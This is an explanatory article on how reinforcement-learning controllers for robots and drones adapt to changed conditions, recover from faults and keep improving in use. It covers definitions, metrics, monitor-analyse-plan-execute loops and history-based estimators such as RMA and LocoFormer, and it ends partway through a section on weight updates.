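# Self-adaptation, self-healing and self-optimisation in reinforcement-learning controllers

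## Learned controllers and the three adaptive properties

A reinforcement-learning controller chooses actions for a robot, drone, vehicle or software agent using a rule it learned by trial and error, rather than one written by a programmer as in older controllers. Engineers usually do most of the training before the machine goes into service, where it encounters heavier loads, colder batteries, worn motors and broken sensors. Three properties describe how the controller should respond. Self-adaptation keeps performance acceptable when the surroundings, the task load or the machine's own body change. Self-healing detects a fault and restores acceptable operation without human repair. Self-optimisation improves performance during use when nothing has gone wrong. The terms come from the management of large computer systems and overlap in ordinary use, so they need exact definitions before anyone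 can test whether a method provides each property.

### States, actions, rewards and policies

*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Reichhuber and Tomforde, 2022) describes reinforcement learning for self-managing systems as a loop in discrete time steps. At step t, the learner receives a description of the current state, s_t, and picks an action, a_t. One step later, it receives the new state, s_{t+1}, and a reward, r_{t+1}, which is a numerical score for the result. For a delivery drone with four rotors, the state includes position, speed and tilt, the actions are thrust commands to the motors, and the reward might rise with progress towards the address and fall with energy use and near-collisions.

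The policy, written π, is the learned function that turns observations into actions. In most current systems it is a neural network, and its adjustable numbers are its weights. Training changes the weights so as to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over a run. Wind and sensor noise make every run different, so the quantity to maximise is an average over possible runs, the expected return:

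J(π) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, though some authors set it to 1 for runs of fixed length. "Controller" refers to the whole decision system that issues commands, which includes the policy and whatever runs beside it, such as a fault detector or a component that blocks forbidden actions.

### Conditions that the sensors do not show

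A drone measures its tilt, but usually not the weight of its parcel, the density of the air or the fraction of commanded thrust that each ageing motor still delivers. These unmeasured quantities affect what the drone's actions do, and together they form the hidden conditions, c.

The standard notation for this is a family of decision processes, one for each value of c. In *Observations Meet Actions*, Gu, Cao and colleagues (2025) write each member as M(c) = (S, A, T_c, r_c). All members share the same states S and actions A. The transition rule T_c(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, depends on c, and the reward r_c may too. An earlier version, *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (2013), lets only the transition rule vary and holds the hidden parameters fixed during a task. Fixing them makes inference much simpler, because they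 don't change while the agent is estimating them.

Performance now depends on both the policy and the conditions. J(π, c) is the expected return of policy π under conditions c, and J*(c) = max J(π, c) is the best return any policy can achieve under c. A policy can come close to J*(c) without knowing c exactly. Gu and colleagues distinguish the information needed to identify the hidden conditions from the information needed to act well under them, which can be much less. If thin air and a worn battery both require five per cent more throttle, the drone does not need to know which one it is facing.

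Real conditions also change over time, which the simplest versions of the theory leave out. In *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, Biedenkapp (2026) objects that the field has treated c as one static signal, and he divides it by origin. Payload and terrain come from outside the agent and tend to stay constant for a while, then change suddenly. Battery charge and actuator wear result from the agent's own behaviour and change gradually. The difference matters because a method tuned to detect sudden changes can miss gradual ones.

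### Training in simulation, use in the world

Trial and error on real hardware is slow and breaks things. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) reports that collecting roughly 130,000 demonstration episodes for the robot policy RT-1 took 13 robots 17 months. In simulation, one group trained a walking policy for the four-legged robot ANYmal using thousands of simulated copies in parallel. Training took under four minutes for flat ground and about twenty for rough ground, and the policy then ran on the physical robot.

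Every simulator, however, is inaccurate in some way. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, which is the difference between one policy's returns in the two, |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|. Only the performance gap has to be small, and it can be small even with a rather poor simulator if the policy tolerates the simulator's errors. But a policy can also exploit those errors to get a high return in simulation.

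Many of the effects that simulators omit change over a machine's working life. Motor torque scales with battery voltage, which sags under load and varies with temperature and age, yet Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators rarely model the battery. Simulators also typically omit wear, which alters stiffness, vibration and the play in joints.

The usual remedy is domain randomisation, in which engineers train the policy in many versions of the simulator, each with randomly drawn masses, friction values, delays or camera images, so that the real world looks like one more variation. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) varied the physics for a robot arm that pushes an object to a target. The policy trained only in simulation but performed about as well on the real arm.

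Domain randomisation is not always enough. He and Xu describe a 2018 case in which a four-legged robot's policy transferred only after engineers improved the simulated actuators and randomised the parameters that were still uncertain. Automatic versions widen or narrow the ranges according to how the policy performs at their edges, but, as *Physical AI* (2026) points out, they still cover only the parameters that someone chose to vary.

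Randomisation can also reduce performance, and a toy example from Biedenkapp shows why. A hidden bit c and the action are each 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. A policy that receives c earns 1 every time. If c is set by a fair coin toss, a policy without access to it earns one half on average, whatever it does. Robots seldom face such an extreme case, but the same averaging occurs whenever different conditions call for different actions in the same visible state. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) proves more generally that when conditions call for incompatible actions, a policy that sees only the current state must fall short of the optimum by some minimum amount under at least one of them. *Contextualize Me* (2022) conjectures that the shortfall grows as the range of conditions widens and as small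 changes in c have larger effects.

The 2026 work finds, however, that policies without any knowledge of c often do well when mass or friction varies only slightly. *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (2020) reports policies for a four-legged robot that were trained without randomisation. In simulation, they coped with modelling errors larger than the ranges earlier work had randomised over, and they then ran on the physical robot. The case for randomising, or for inferring c during use, therefore depends on how much the best action changes with c, which varies between machines.

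### From autonomic computing to three definitions

The vocabulary of self-healing and self-optimisation goes back to IBM. In March 2001 its head of research, Paul Horn, gave a keynote address on autonomic computing, which he named after the autonomic nervous system, the system that governs heart rate and body temperature without conscious attention. IBM published a manifesto that October. The company was worried about complexity, because software had grown to tens of millions of lines and skilled people had to install, tune and repair it by hand.

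Two IBM researchers, Kephart and Chess (2003), gave the idea its lasting form in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, which lists four aspects of self-management. Self-configuration sets up components according to high-level goals. Self-optimisation continually looks for ways to improve performance or cut cost. Self-healing detects, diagnoses and repairs localised problems in software and hardware. Self-protection defends against attacks and cascading failures.

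Self-adaptation became the name of the whole field rather than one of the four IBM aspects. Weyns (2020), in *An Introduction to Self-Adaptive Systems*, a standard textbook, acknowledges that the term has no generally agreed definition and treats the four aspects as goals that a self-adaptive system may have. More recent work, such as *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), also uses the term broadly. Many authors would therefore call all three properties self-adaptation. Here the word has the narrower sense given at the start, because describing how adaptation, repair and improvement interfere with one another requires a separate name for each.

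The definitions need two numbers, both fixed in advance. J_min is the lowest acceptable performance, and T_max is the longest tolerable time below J_min after a fault. The controller may change itself during use, so π_t denotes its policy at time t.

A controller is self-adaptive over a set of conditions C if J(π_t, c) stays at or above J_min for every c in C, apart from brief dips after a change. A claim of self-adaptation has to state C, because a promise to adapt to anything cannot be tested. *Adaptation to Unknown Situations as the Holy Grail of Learning-Based Self-Adaptive Systems* (Dusparic and Cardozo, 2021) separates "known unknowns", which a system has not yet encountered but has some means of handling, from "unknown unknowns", which neither the system nor its designers anticipated. Learning methods address the known unknowns.

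Self-healing concerns faults, which are defects in a sensor, an actuator or the decision system that can lead to failure. If a fault pushes J below J_min, the controller must bring it back above J_min within T_max, without human repair. A broken rotor also lowers J*(c), so J_min may no longer be physically achievable. For such cases, the designer must set a lower minimum for damaged operation, such as a controlled landing, before the damage occurs, because otherwise almost any outcome could count as recovery.

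In self-optimisation, the gap J*(c) − J(π_t, c) shrinks over time while c stays the same. Adaptation and healing are judged against the minimum acceptable performance, J_min, whereas optimisation is judged against the best achievable performance, J*(c). A drone whose performance stays just above J_min for years can therefore adapt successfully without ever optimising.

| Property | What sets it off | What it changes | What counts as success |
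|---|---|---|---|
| Self-adaptation | A change in c | The response to the new conditions, with or without new weights | J stays at or above J_min across the stated set C |
| Self-healing | A fault | The use of the damaged part, or the part of the controller in charge | J is back above J_min within T_max |
| Self-optimisation | A remaining gap, with c unchanged | Weights or settings | J moves closer to J*(c) |

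J is an average over many possible runs, so engineers cannot measure it directly on a drone in flight. For all three properties, they have to estimate it from recent rewards or tracking errors. A longer window makes the estimate less noisy but slower to reflect changes.

### Three hard cases

If the drone picks up a heavy parcel, conditions change abruptly but nothing is broken, so keeping the drone in the air is self-adaptation. The policy may do nothing special to achieve this. *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* loaded its physical robot with a box of bricks to find the most it could carry without falling. A policy can pass such a test through ordinary feedback, with the motors pushing harder when the body sinks.

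Weyns defines two principles of self-adaptation. The external principle requires only that the system handle change with little or no human help. The internal principle requires a separate feedback loop that monitors the working part of the system and adjusts it. A merely robust policy meets at most the external principle. The definition above is based on outcome, so it includes the robust policy, and any account of the policy's success has to explain separately how it was achieved. If the drone later finds a more efficient way to fly with the same parcel aboard, it has begun to self-optimise.

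A slowly wearing motor is harder to classify. At 97 per cent of its original thrust, the wear is simply part of c, and at 50 per cent most engineers would call the motor faulty. This kind of fault is called loss of effectiveness, meaning that a command produces only a fraction of its normal effect. There is no natural boundary between the two figures, so the threshold should be set on the component. Wear counts as a fault once thrust falls below a stated fraction of its rated value, regardless of flight performance. A threshold on J would register the fault too late, because a controller that compensates well can keep J above J_min until shortly before the motor fails. Until the wear counts as a fault, the controller only has to adapt to it, and afterwards the fault must also be detected. Reichhuber and Tomforde list wear among the changes that a learning system must be able to notice, since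 reinforcement learning typically assumes that the problem is static or drifts slowly enough to need no special handling.

In the third case the air is calm, the hardware is sound and the parcel is the same, but the policy has kept learning in use and its latest updates have made it worse. Self-optimisation caused the problem, but fixing it requires self-healing because the defect is now in the decision system. Kephart and Chess described a close parallel, in which an accounting system installs five new software modules. Minutes later, automatic tests find faulty output in three of them, and the system immediately returns to its old version. A diagnostic component then identifies the module that caused the fault.

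For a policy, the equivalent is to restore earlier weights. Not every dip in performance calls for that, since a learner has to try actions that turn out badly, and some small losses are part of improving. A drop below J_min is a fault. A lasting drop below the level before the update is also a fault if the designer says so beforehand. Restoring old weights also discards any useful learning that came after them. In *Evaluation issues in Autonomic Computing*, McCann and Huebscher warn about this sort of damage when they require that healing should not harm the system further, for instance by introducing new bugs or losing vital settings.

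### How to measure each property

Time is the natural measure of self-adaptation. McCann and Huebscher measure it in two ways. Reaction time starts when the environment changes and ends when the system has recognised the change, chosen a response and prepared to carry it out. Time to adapt starts when the system identifies the need for a change and ends when the change has safely taken effect. The two periods overlap, so an "adaptation time" of 0.5 seconds is ambiguous unless the report specifies which was measured. He and Xu list time-to-threshold, a related measure from the study of transfer between tasks. For a drone, this would be the time or experience needed to get back to J_min.

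Speed alone can mislead, so McCann and Huebscher also measure sensitivity. Their audio player, Kendra, switched between sound encodings as network bandwidth changed. On slow connections, high sensitivity made matters worse because the switching interfered with delivering the sound. On erratic connections, the player sometimes missed a change while still dealing with the previous one. Retention, another measure in He and Xu, is how well the system still does on earlier tasks after adapting. A drone that has learned to carry parcels and now flies badly without one would score poorly.

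Measuring self-healing requires both a recovery rate and a recovery time. The recovery rate is the share of faults of a specified kind after which J returns above J_min within T_max. Recovery time averaged over only the successful recoveries would make a system look better than it is if it recovers quickly from some faults and never from the others.

*Towards Verification of Self-Healing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Horeis and Rinaldo, 2023) divides recovery into monitoring, diagnosis, adaptation and testing, each with its own rate. If a fault occurs at time t_f, the probability that monitoring has detected it by time t is 1 − e^(−θ(t − t_f)), where θ is the detection rate. With θ at ten per second, detection takes 0.1 seconds on average, but about one fault in twenty is still undetected after 0.3 seconds. If the other steps follow the same distribution, with rates δ, μ and τ, and run in sequence,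 the mean time to recover is 1/θ + 1/δ + 1/μ + 1/τ.

Average recovery times are a poor guide when a late recovery means a crash, so Horeis and Rinaldo allow a worst-case version in which each step takes the longest time permitted. The sum of these limits is then compared with T_max. Their tool covers only part of their scheme, since it omits testing and, for single components, models only the repair step.

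The measure for self-optimisation is regret, the return lost by not having acted optimally from the start. Over K runs under constant conditions,

Regret(K) = [J*(c) − J(π₁, c)] + … + [J*(c) − J(π_K, c)]

If regret divided by K tends to zero, the average gap is closing. Regret also includes the losses from every bad experiment along the way, which a comparison of first and last performance would hide. However, calculating it requires J*(c), which nobody knows for a real drone in real weather. A common substitute is the performance of the best specialist policy available for those conditions, but if that specialist is weak, the measured regret will be too low.

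### The monitor-analyse-plan-execute loop

Kephart and Chess also proposed the design that most self-managing systems still follow. A manager surrounds the part that does the work and repeats four steps (monitor, analyse, plan and execute) using a shared store of knowledge. *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (Mahdavi Hezavehi, 2025) still treats this loop, usually abbreviated MAPE-K, as the reference design.

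Suppose one of the delivery drone's motors loses a fifth of its thrust in flight.

- **Monitor.** The manager records motor currents, tilt, position error and the commands that the policy sends.
- **Analyse.** It compares these readings with a model of the healthy drone held in the knowledge store. The difference between predicted and measured values is the residual. Here it shows a steady lean towards one corner, which fits a weak motor, though it also fits a parcel that has slipped. The manager then estimates whether performance will stay above J_min.
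- **Plan.** It compares the options. Mahdavi Hezavehi describes a system for small drones that chooses among three: stabilise the aircraft so that it can finish its flight, send it into a holding pattern, or land it where it is.
- **Execute.** It carries out the choice by changing settings, loading other weights or handing control to a recovery module, a separate controller that takes over near a failure and later hands control back.

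The steps share a knowledge store, which holds the model of the healthy drone, J_min and T_max, the results of earlier interventions, and older weights in case a newer set has to be discarded.

Every step of adaptation is under time pressure. Mahdavi Hezavehi stresses the delay between triggering an adaptation and seeing its effect, and a drone whose plan ignores this delay may start landing with too little height left. In Weyns's account, the manager falls back on a fail-safe mode when it finds no acceptable option in time. He also describes the classic safety rule of changing a component only while it is idle. A web service can wait for an idle moment, but a drone in the air has only the interval between two motor commands.

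The learned policy's place in this picture depends on the design. Reichhuber and Tomforde put reinforcement learning in the manager, where it chooses settings for a conventional system underneath. In many robots, the policy is the managed part and issues motor commands, while a learning algorithm above it adjusts the weights. In a third arrangement, a single network with fixed weights infers the hidden conditions from recent observations and responds to them, so monitoring, analysis and planning happen inside one function. Kephart and Chess expected the line between manager and managed part to fade in this way. This arrangement also removes the separate analysis step, where an engineer could have checked whether the drone was compensating for a heavy parcel or a failing motor.

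## Adapting with fixed weights by inferring hidden conditions

A policy with frozen weights computes a fixed function, but its output still depends on its input. If the input contains evidence about the hidden conditions, the policy can fly the drone differently with a heavy parcel than with a light one. The drone's recent history contains such evidence. If a given throttle produces less climb than it did a minute ago, the drone has become heavier or its motors have weakened, and a network that receives both the commands and the resulting motion can estimate the change.

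*In-Context Learning for Robots* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls this history-based adaptation and contrasts it with fine-tuning, which stores new evidence in the weights. Evidence in the weights survives a restart, whereas a drone that keeps it only in working memory must find out about its parcel again. But restarting also erases any wrong conclusions, and the drone still flies with the weights that engineers tested.

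### Two-stage training

In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) introduced Rapid Motor Adaptation, the version that most later work builds on. The method uses a simulator's exact values for conditions that a real robot cannot measure. They developed it for the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot weighing about 12 kg.

In the first stage, the simulator supplies the true conditions c as 17 numbers: the mass and position of the load, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction and the local height of the ground. A small network, the encoder μ, compresses them into eight numbers, z = μ(c). The policy receives z together with 30 measurements of the robot's state and its own previous action, and outputs a target position for each joint:

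a_t = π(x_t, a_{t−1}, z)

Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together to raise the expected return, so z comes to contain the information about c that helps the policy choose actions and can leave out the rest.

The real robot has no access to c, so the second stage trains a replacement for the encoder. This estimator, φ, receives the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second, and outputs its own eight numbers, ẑ. Training minimises the squared error

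L(φ) = E[ ‖ẑ − μ(c)‖² ]

This is ordinary supervised learning, because the simulator provides the true z for every stretch of history. If the robot walked using the true z during training, the estimator would train only on good walking, and its first mistakes in use would put the robot into states that the training never covered. Kumar and colleagues therefore had the policy walk using the estimator's output, which was random at first, and paired the resulting clumsier histories with the true z.

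The first stage took about 24 hours on a desktop computer with one graphics processor, and the second took three hours. On the robot, the policy issues commands 100 times a second, using the latest value of ẑ, which the estimator updates ten times a second.

In simulation, with conditions that changed at random during each run and slightly exceeded the training ranges, the robot succeeded in 73.5 per cent of runs using its estimate of z. Giving it the true z raised this to only 76.2 per cent. A domain-randomised policy trained over the same ranges, with no estimate, succeeded in 62.4 per cent, and the two-stage policy with its estimator switched off succeeded in 52.1 per cent. A policy that has learned to rely on z therefore does worse without it than one that never had it, so a study that uses the switched-off version as its only comparison can overstate the benefit of estimation.

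In hardware tests, the A1 crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90 per cent of runs, with its feet covered in plastic. In the run that Kumar and colleagues plotted, two of the eight numbers changed when the feet began to slip and stayed changed after the gait had recovered. That fits an estimate of a slippery surface better than a momentary reaction to a stumble. Other researchers have since based a quadrotor controller on the same method.

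### Estimating a changed body

The 2021 work varied loads, ground and motor strength. In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Li, Ai and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to the range of movement of the robot's joints. Their policy receives a description of the body, including joint ranges, torque limits and trunk mass. They trained it in simulation on many altered versions of one robot, the 15.7 kg Unitree Go2, and then froze its weights. To train the estimator, they recorded 147 million time steps across 36 combinations of joint range and trunk mass, and again minimised squared error.

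Li and colleagues built the estimator in two forms. The explicit form outputs each joint's range, torque limit and nominal position, plus the trunk mass. The latent form replaces the joint quantities with the policy's internal encoding of them, which may have no clear physical meaning. In simulation, with either form, the controller performed nearly as well as a policy given the true values. The researchers used the explicit form on the robot because they could inspect its estimates during trials.

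The estimator uses a window of 20 time steps, or 0.4 seconds at 50 steps per second. Its error was lowest with about 50 steps, but the shorter window is a compromise between accuracy and efficiency. After an abrupt change, the estimates converged within 0.4 seconds, which is also how long the last observation from before the change takes to leave the window.

For the hardware tests, the researchers added one or two 2.5 kg battery packs to the trunk, or restricted all three joints of the front right leg. They limited the joints in software by making the motors push back hard against any movement outside a set range. The leg itself was undamaged, whereas a joint that had really seized might also add friction or give false position readings. The "locked" leg also kept 30% or 10% of its normal range of movement. They ran ten trials per setting and counted a trial as a failure if the robot fell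 or a joint moved dangerously fast.

| Condition from the start of the trial | Successes without adaptation | Successes with adaptation | Average time to failure, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg at 0.3 of its range | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 5 s and 13 s |
| Leg at 0.1 of its range | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 2 s and 4 s |
| 2.5 kg payload | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 6 s and 12 s |
| 5 kg payload | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 4 s and 10 s |

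Adaptation helped in every row, but the robot still failed half the time with 5 kg and mostly failed with the tightest joint limits. With only ten trials, a difference of three successes against none could easily be chance. The comparison also favours the method, because the version without adaptation was the same policy given the description of an unaltered Go2. Kumar and colleagues had found that such a policy does worse than a domain-randomised policy trained without any description, and the hardware trials did not include one of those.

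Li and colleagues also changed the robot's body while it was walking, but they show representative trials of this and give no success rates. When the leg's range shrank, the robot kept that foot on the ground as a crutch and swung the opposite front leg forward. With 5 kg added, it lowered its trunk and kept all four feet on the ground for longer.

### Doing without a separate estimator

A third design drops the estimator and gives the policy its whole recent history. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained a single policy this way for walking and wheeled robots. All three work for Skild AI, which builds LocoFormer, so they have a commercial interest in the results. The Robot Report identifies Pathak as the company's co-founder and chief executive. It also describes the Skild Brain, which the company says can adapt to lost limbs and jammed wheels.

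Their training set consisted of about 100,000 procedurally generated robots, meaning that a program assembled them at random within set rules. There were two-legged and four-legged bodies, with and without wheels, and widely varying masses, joint limits and motor settings. The policy never receives a description of its body. During training it makes several attempts in a row with the same robot and keeps its memory between them, and the quantity to maximise is the total reward over all k attempts:

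J = E[ R₁ + R₂ + … + R_k ]

where R_i is the discounted reward from attempt i. An early fall lowers the total, but what happened in that fall can raise the reward from later attempts. Training therefore favours policies that make use of their failures.

The network is a variant of the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, that processes history in segments of 128 steps. Each of its six layers can use information from the previous segment, so information can carry across up to 896 steps, or about 18 seconds.

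Liu and colleagues tested the policy in simulation on ten commercial and research robots that were not in the training set, using 1,000 randomised environments for each. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how far the robot got towards a randomly chosen goal. The policy averaged 0.96 with no preparation and 0.98 after five seconds of adaptation. Specialist policies, each trained on the robot it was tested on, averaged 0.99. A recurrent network, which compresses the past into a fixed-size internal state, averaged 0.37 after the same training.

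Much of the benefit of the five seconds came from TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankles, whose score rose from 0.87 to 0.96. Most of the other robots already scored close to the maximum.

In more severe tests on hardware, Liu and colleagues locked a Go2's knee while it was walking, again in software, by overriding the joint's target position. The robot tipped forwards, shifted its weight back onto three legs and was walking after two to three seconds. They also cut off the lower legs. The robot stepped in place for seven or eight seconds, then moved forward on its stumps with large swings from the thigh. (A figure caption in the same paper gives this time as tens of seconds.) According to Skild AI's *The case for an omni-bodied robot brain* (2025), a specialist controller flipped over after the same damage.

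The training set included no three-legged robots and no robots with missing lower legs. The tests show that these recoveries can happen on hardware with one set of weights. But the paper doesn't report the number of trials or the success rate for any test, so readers can't calculate the recovery rate that a claim of self-healing would need.

### How much history is useful

The window in Li and colleagues' method covers 0.4 seconds, and LocoFormer's memory is about 45 times as long. The better length depends on how much the policy has to infer. A Go2 that may have gained a few kilograms or lost some movement in one leg differs from the standard model in a few parameters, and almost every step gives evidence of them. Lengthening Li and colleagues' window past 50 steps helped little or even increased the error. A policy that could be controlling any of 100,000 bodies needs more evidence. When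 Liu and colleagues doubled the range of physical variation, robots with more time to adapt stayed upright longer, and the improvement continued over several seconds.

The recurrent network's score of 0.37 is limited evidence about memory, because such a network can in principle carry information for as long as the transformer can. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to architecture. A better comparison is a transformer that received a description of the body but had only 64 steps of history, a little over a second. It averaged 0.78 but scored only 0.07 on TRON1. The correct description did not make up for the missing history, presumably because it omitted much of the physics that also varied.

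Li and colleagues report the opposite ranking: a policy that maps history straight to actions generally did worse than either of their estimators. By the paper's notation, though, that policy received the same short window, so the result is weak evidence about a policy with 18 seconds of memory. Kumar and colleagues had also tried feeding half a second of history straight into the policy and got unnatural gaits and poor performance. Separate estimators seem to be the better choice when history is short and computing power is limited. Training LocoFormer took 500 times as much computation as training one specialist, which is a small amount per robot when spread across 100,000 robots but a large amount for an operator with one.

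Adaptation from history has also spread to robot arms and hands. *DexFormer* (2026) describes a single policy that uses its history to infer which robot hand it is controlling, without a separate estimator, and can operate unfamiliar hands. The large manipulation model in the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) implicitly identifies the robot's body from what has happened so far in a task. *MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) splits memory by purpose. Camera images from up to the last 54 seconds let a robot change its grasp after failing to pick something up, and a running text summary keeps track of completed steps for up to 15 minutes. In *RoboTTT* (2026), a model with 8,000 steps of context scored 63 per cent higher on task completion than the same model with 1,000, although it also learns during deployment, which comes close to updating weights.

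### Explicit or latent estimates

Engineers can check an explicit estimate, such as "trunk mass 4.8 kg above normal", against a scale and also use it as a fault alarm, but they cannot do either with eight unlabelled numbers. The evidence is mixed on which of the two gives better control.

In Kumar and colleagues' simulations, an estimator that had to output the 17 physical quantities led to success in only 56.5 per cent of runs, 17 percentage points below the latent version and below even the domain-randomised policy. Li and colleagues found that both forms worked well. The most likely reason for the difference is that Kumar and colleagues' estimator had a harder task. Half a second of walking may not be enough to distinguish the effects of twelve motor strengths, a load and ground friction, whereas a restricted joint or a heavier trunk clearly affects how the robot moves.

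Ren, Zhu and Xiong (2026), in *LOAD*, ran the most informative comparison, because they tested the two kinds separately and together. A Go2 had to walk along a narrow beam with a lopsided load. One network estimated the mass, centre of mass and rotational inertia of the loaded torso, and another produced six unlabelled numbers that reinforcement learning shaped directly. With 8 kg on a beam 8 cm wide, the simulated success rates were:

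| Information given to the policy | Success |
|---|---|
| Neither estimate | 41.7% |
| Explicit estimate | 62.0% |
| True inertial values | 78.6% |
| Latent features | 91.7% |
| Explicit estimate and latent features | 95.3% |

The latent features beat even the true inertial values. Training randomised friction, sensor bias and command delay as well as mass and inertia, and the recent history carries traces of all of them. The combination helped more on the real robot than in those last two rows. On a 10 cm beam, the robot could carry no load with latent features alone, but carried 6 kg with both.

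Some designs fall in between. *SplitAdapter* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that keeps one estimate for the box it is carrying, including an explicit mass, and a separate latent estimate for its own dynamics, so that the two effects are not mixed in a single code. *Proprioceptive Force Estimation for Quadruped Locomotion and Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) proposes estimating the total force on the body in three directions without identifying its cause. The robot can use this estimate to lean against a push or a load, but not to tell which of the two it is.

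### Conditions outside the training range

Every estimator here learned from examples, and its accuracy outside them is not guaranteed. Ren and colleagues trained with loads up to 8 kg, and the errors in estimated mass and inertia grew beyond that. A perfect estimator would not have solved the problem, because the policy that received the true values also got worse at 10 to 12 kg, having never practised walking with such a load. With 12 kg, the version that used a depth camera and both kinds of estimate succeeded less than half the time on every beam width.

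Widening the training range helps a policy with fixed weights handle heavier loads. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a simulated 15 kg load on a 19 kg two-legged robot. A policy trained with loads up to 3 kg completed 3 per cent of its test segments. An RMA-style policy trained with loads up to 20 kg completed 70 per cent, with a spread of 26 points across three training runs, and on a slippery floor it completed 95 per cent. However, it moved cautiously, and its error in following speed commands under the load was 0.44 metres per second, compared with 0.24 for a policy whose weights they had updated for that load.

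Adaptation can also lower performance when nothing has changed. *RoboAda* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested a frozen robot-arm policy in simulation under hidden changes such as weakened joints and unexpected loads. An RMA-style estimator raised the policy's success rate under those changes only from 33.0 to 44.8 per cent. On an unaltered robot, it lowered success from 95 to 90 per cent because it corrected for faults that did not exist.

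Their alternative keeps the policy frozen and corrects its commands on the way to the motors. A model of the healthy robot looks at each movement that has just taken place and calculates the command, ν, that a healthy robot would have needed to produce it. The method compares ν with the command actually sent, x, under three hypotheses for each direction of movement:

- nothing has changed, so ν = x;
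- the response is scaled or shifted, so ν = ax + b;
- the shift depends on the robot's state, as when a load appears only once the gripper closes.

The method weights each hypothesis by how well it predicts new values of ν that have not yet been used for fitting. If the arm moves half as far as commanded, the fitted value of a settles at 0.5 and the method roughly doubles the next command. In tests, the fitted value reached the true one within four to six batches of commands. The success rate rose to 69.6 per cent under the hidden changes and stayed at 95 per cent without them.

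The method needs no examples of the fault in advance because it fits a few coefficients during use rather than recognising a familiar pattern. It assumes that the policy's plan is still right and only its execution is faulty. Doubling a command does not help if the motor is already near its limit, as Zhang and colleagues saw in the largest movements.

### Changes that look alike

Some conditions leave identical traces in the data, and then no estimator can separate them. Suppose the delivery drone only moves up and down. Ignoring air resistance, its upward acceleration is

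acceleration = ku/m − g

where u is the thrust the policy commands, k the fraction that the motors deliver, m the total mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. The data reveal the ratio k/m but neither quantity alone. A drone that has become 25 per cent heavier and one whose motors have all dropped to 80 per cent of their strength behave in exactly the same way, since 1/1.25 = 0.8.

*Open-World Law-to-Action* (2026) proves that, in models that add up weighted effects, if one effect is always λ times another in the data, the data determine only the combined weight β₁ + λβ₂. The estimator's prior assumptions alone determine how that total is divided between the two effects. For example, friction and a constant force cannot be distinguished while a part moves in one direction. They can be once it reverses, because friction changes sign and the force does not. For robot arms, *Reproducible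 Dynamic Parameter Identification for a Low-Cost Robot Arm* (2026) restates the classical result that motion reveals only certain combinations of masses and inertias. The arm's construction determines these combinations, so a better network would not recover more.

Training by squared error makes such cases harder to notice. When a history fits several conditions, the output with the smallest average error is their mean, weighted by how often each occurred in training. If heavy parcels and weak motors were equally common, the drone's explicit estimate would be a fairly heavy parcel and fairly weak motors, which is wrong in both cases. The policy usually receives no signal that the evidence was ambiguous. The encoder in *Physics-Informed Causal Reasoning for Nonstationary Robot Dynamics* (2026) outputs a variance with its estimate, but in use the system passes on only the mean.

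A latent estimate avoids part of this problem because it doesn't always have to tell weak motors from a parcel. Kumar and colleagues point out that the encoder can map conditions with identical effects to the same z. This does no harm while the drone hovers, since both conditions require the same extra throttle. In a sharp turn, however, weak motors turn the drone more slowly, while a compact parcel near its centre hardly affects turning. An estimate formed in the hover can therefore be wrong when the drone starts to manoeuvre. Deliberately wiggling the drone beforehand would distinguish the two cases, but would use some energy and make the flight less smooth. For maintenance, the distinction matters from the start, because only the drone with weak motors needs repair.

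### Falls while the agent is still finding out

An estimate from history describes past conditions. The context in *Physics-Informed Causal Reasoning for Nonstationary Robot Dynamics*, for instance, updates with new observations but does not forecast the next change. After a change, the policy acts on the wrong conditions until the estimate is corrected, and it keeps working during that time only if it is robust enough without the estimate.

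A test of LocoFormer is the clearest example of this drawback. Liu and colleagues started a Go2 robot upright on its hind legs, each of which touches the ground at a single point. The policy had no information about the robot's body, and Skild AI explains that the robot fell before the policy could work out what the body was and balance it. With the failed attempts still in memory, it walked on the third try and withstood pushes. The first two attempts helped the third, but they were failures under the earlier definition of self-adaptation, which allows only brief dips below J_min.

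A small walking robot can often tolerate that. A drone that loses all lift falls about 0.8 metres in 0.4 seconds, the time Li and colleagues' estimator takes to converge. In the two to three seconds that LocoFormer needed to walk with a locked knee, the drone would fall 20 to 44 metres. Memory across attempts does not help if the first attempt destroys the machine, so T_max for an aircraft has to be compared with the time needed to reach a correct estimate plus the time the new behaviour takes to work.

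## Updating weights and settings while the system is in use

A policy with fixed weights can only use responses it learned in training, however well it estimates the hidden conditions. To gain a new response, the controller has to change during use, based on data the machine is collecting.

Slow adaptation and self-optimisation use the same procedure to update weights and settings. The controller acts and records the results, estimates which change would raise the return, makes that change, and checks whether the return has risen. Adaptation can stop once J is safely above J_min, while self-optimisation continues as long as the remaining gap to J*(c) is worth closing.

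Three parts of the controller can change while the system is in use: the policy's weights, the settings and the learning rule. A policy usually has thousands of weights or more, and changing them can produce entirely new behaviour. Settings are the few numbers that engineers otherwise choose by hand, such as the gain that determines how far a drone tilts for each metre of position error. The learning rule turns experience into new weights and has its own parameters, such as the size of each update.

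### From experience to new weights

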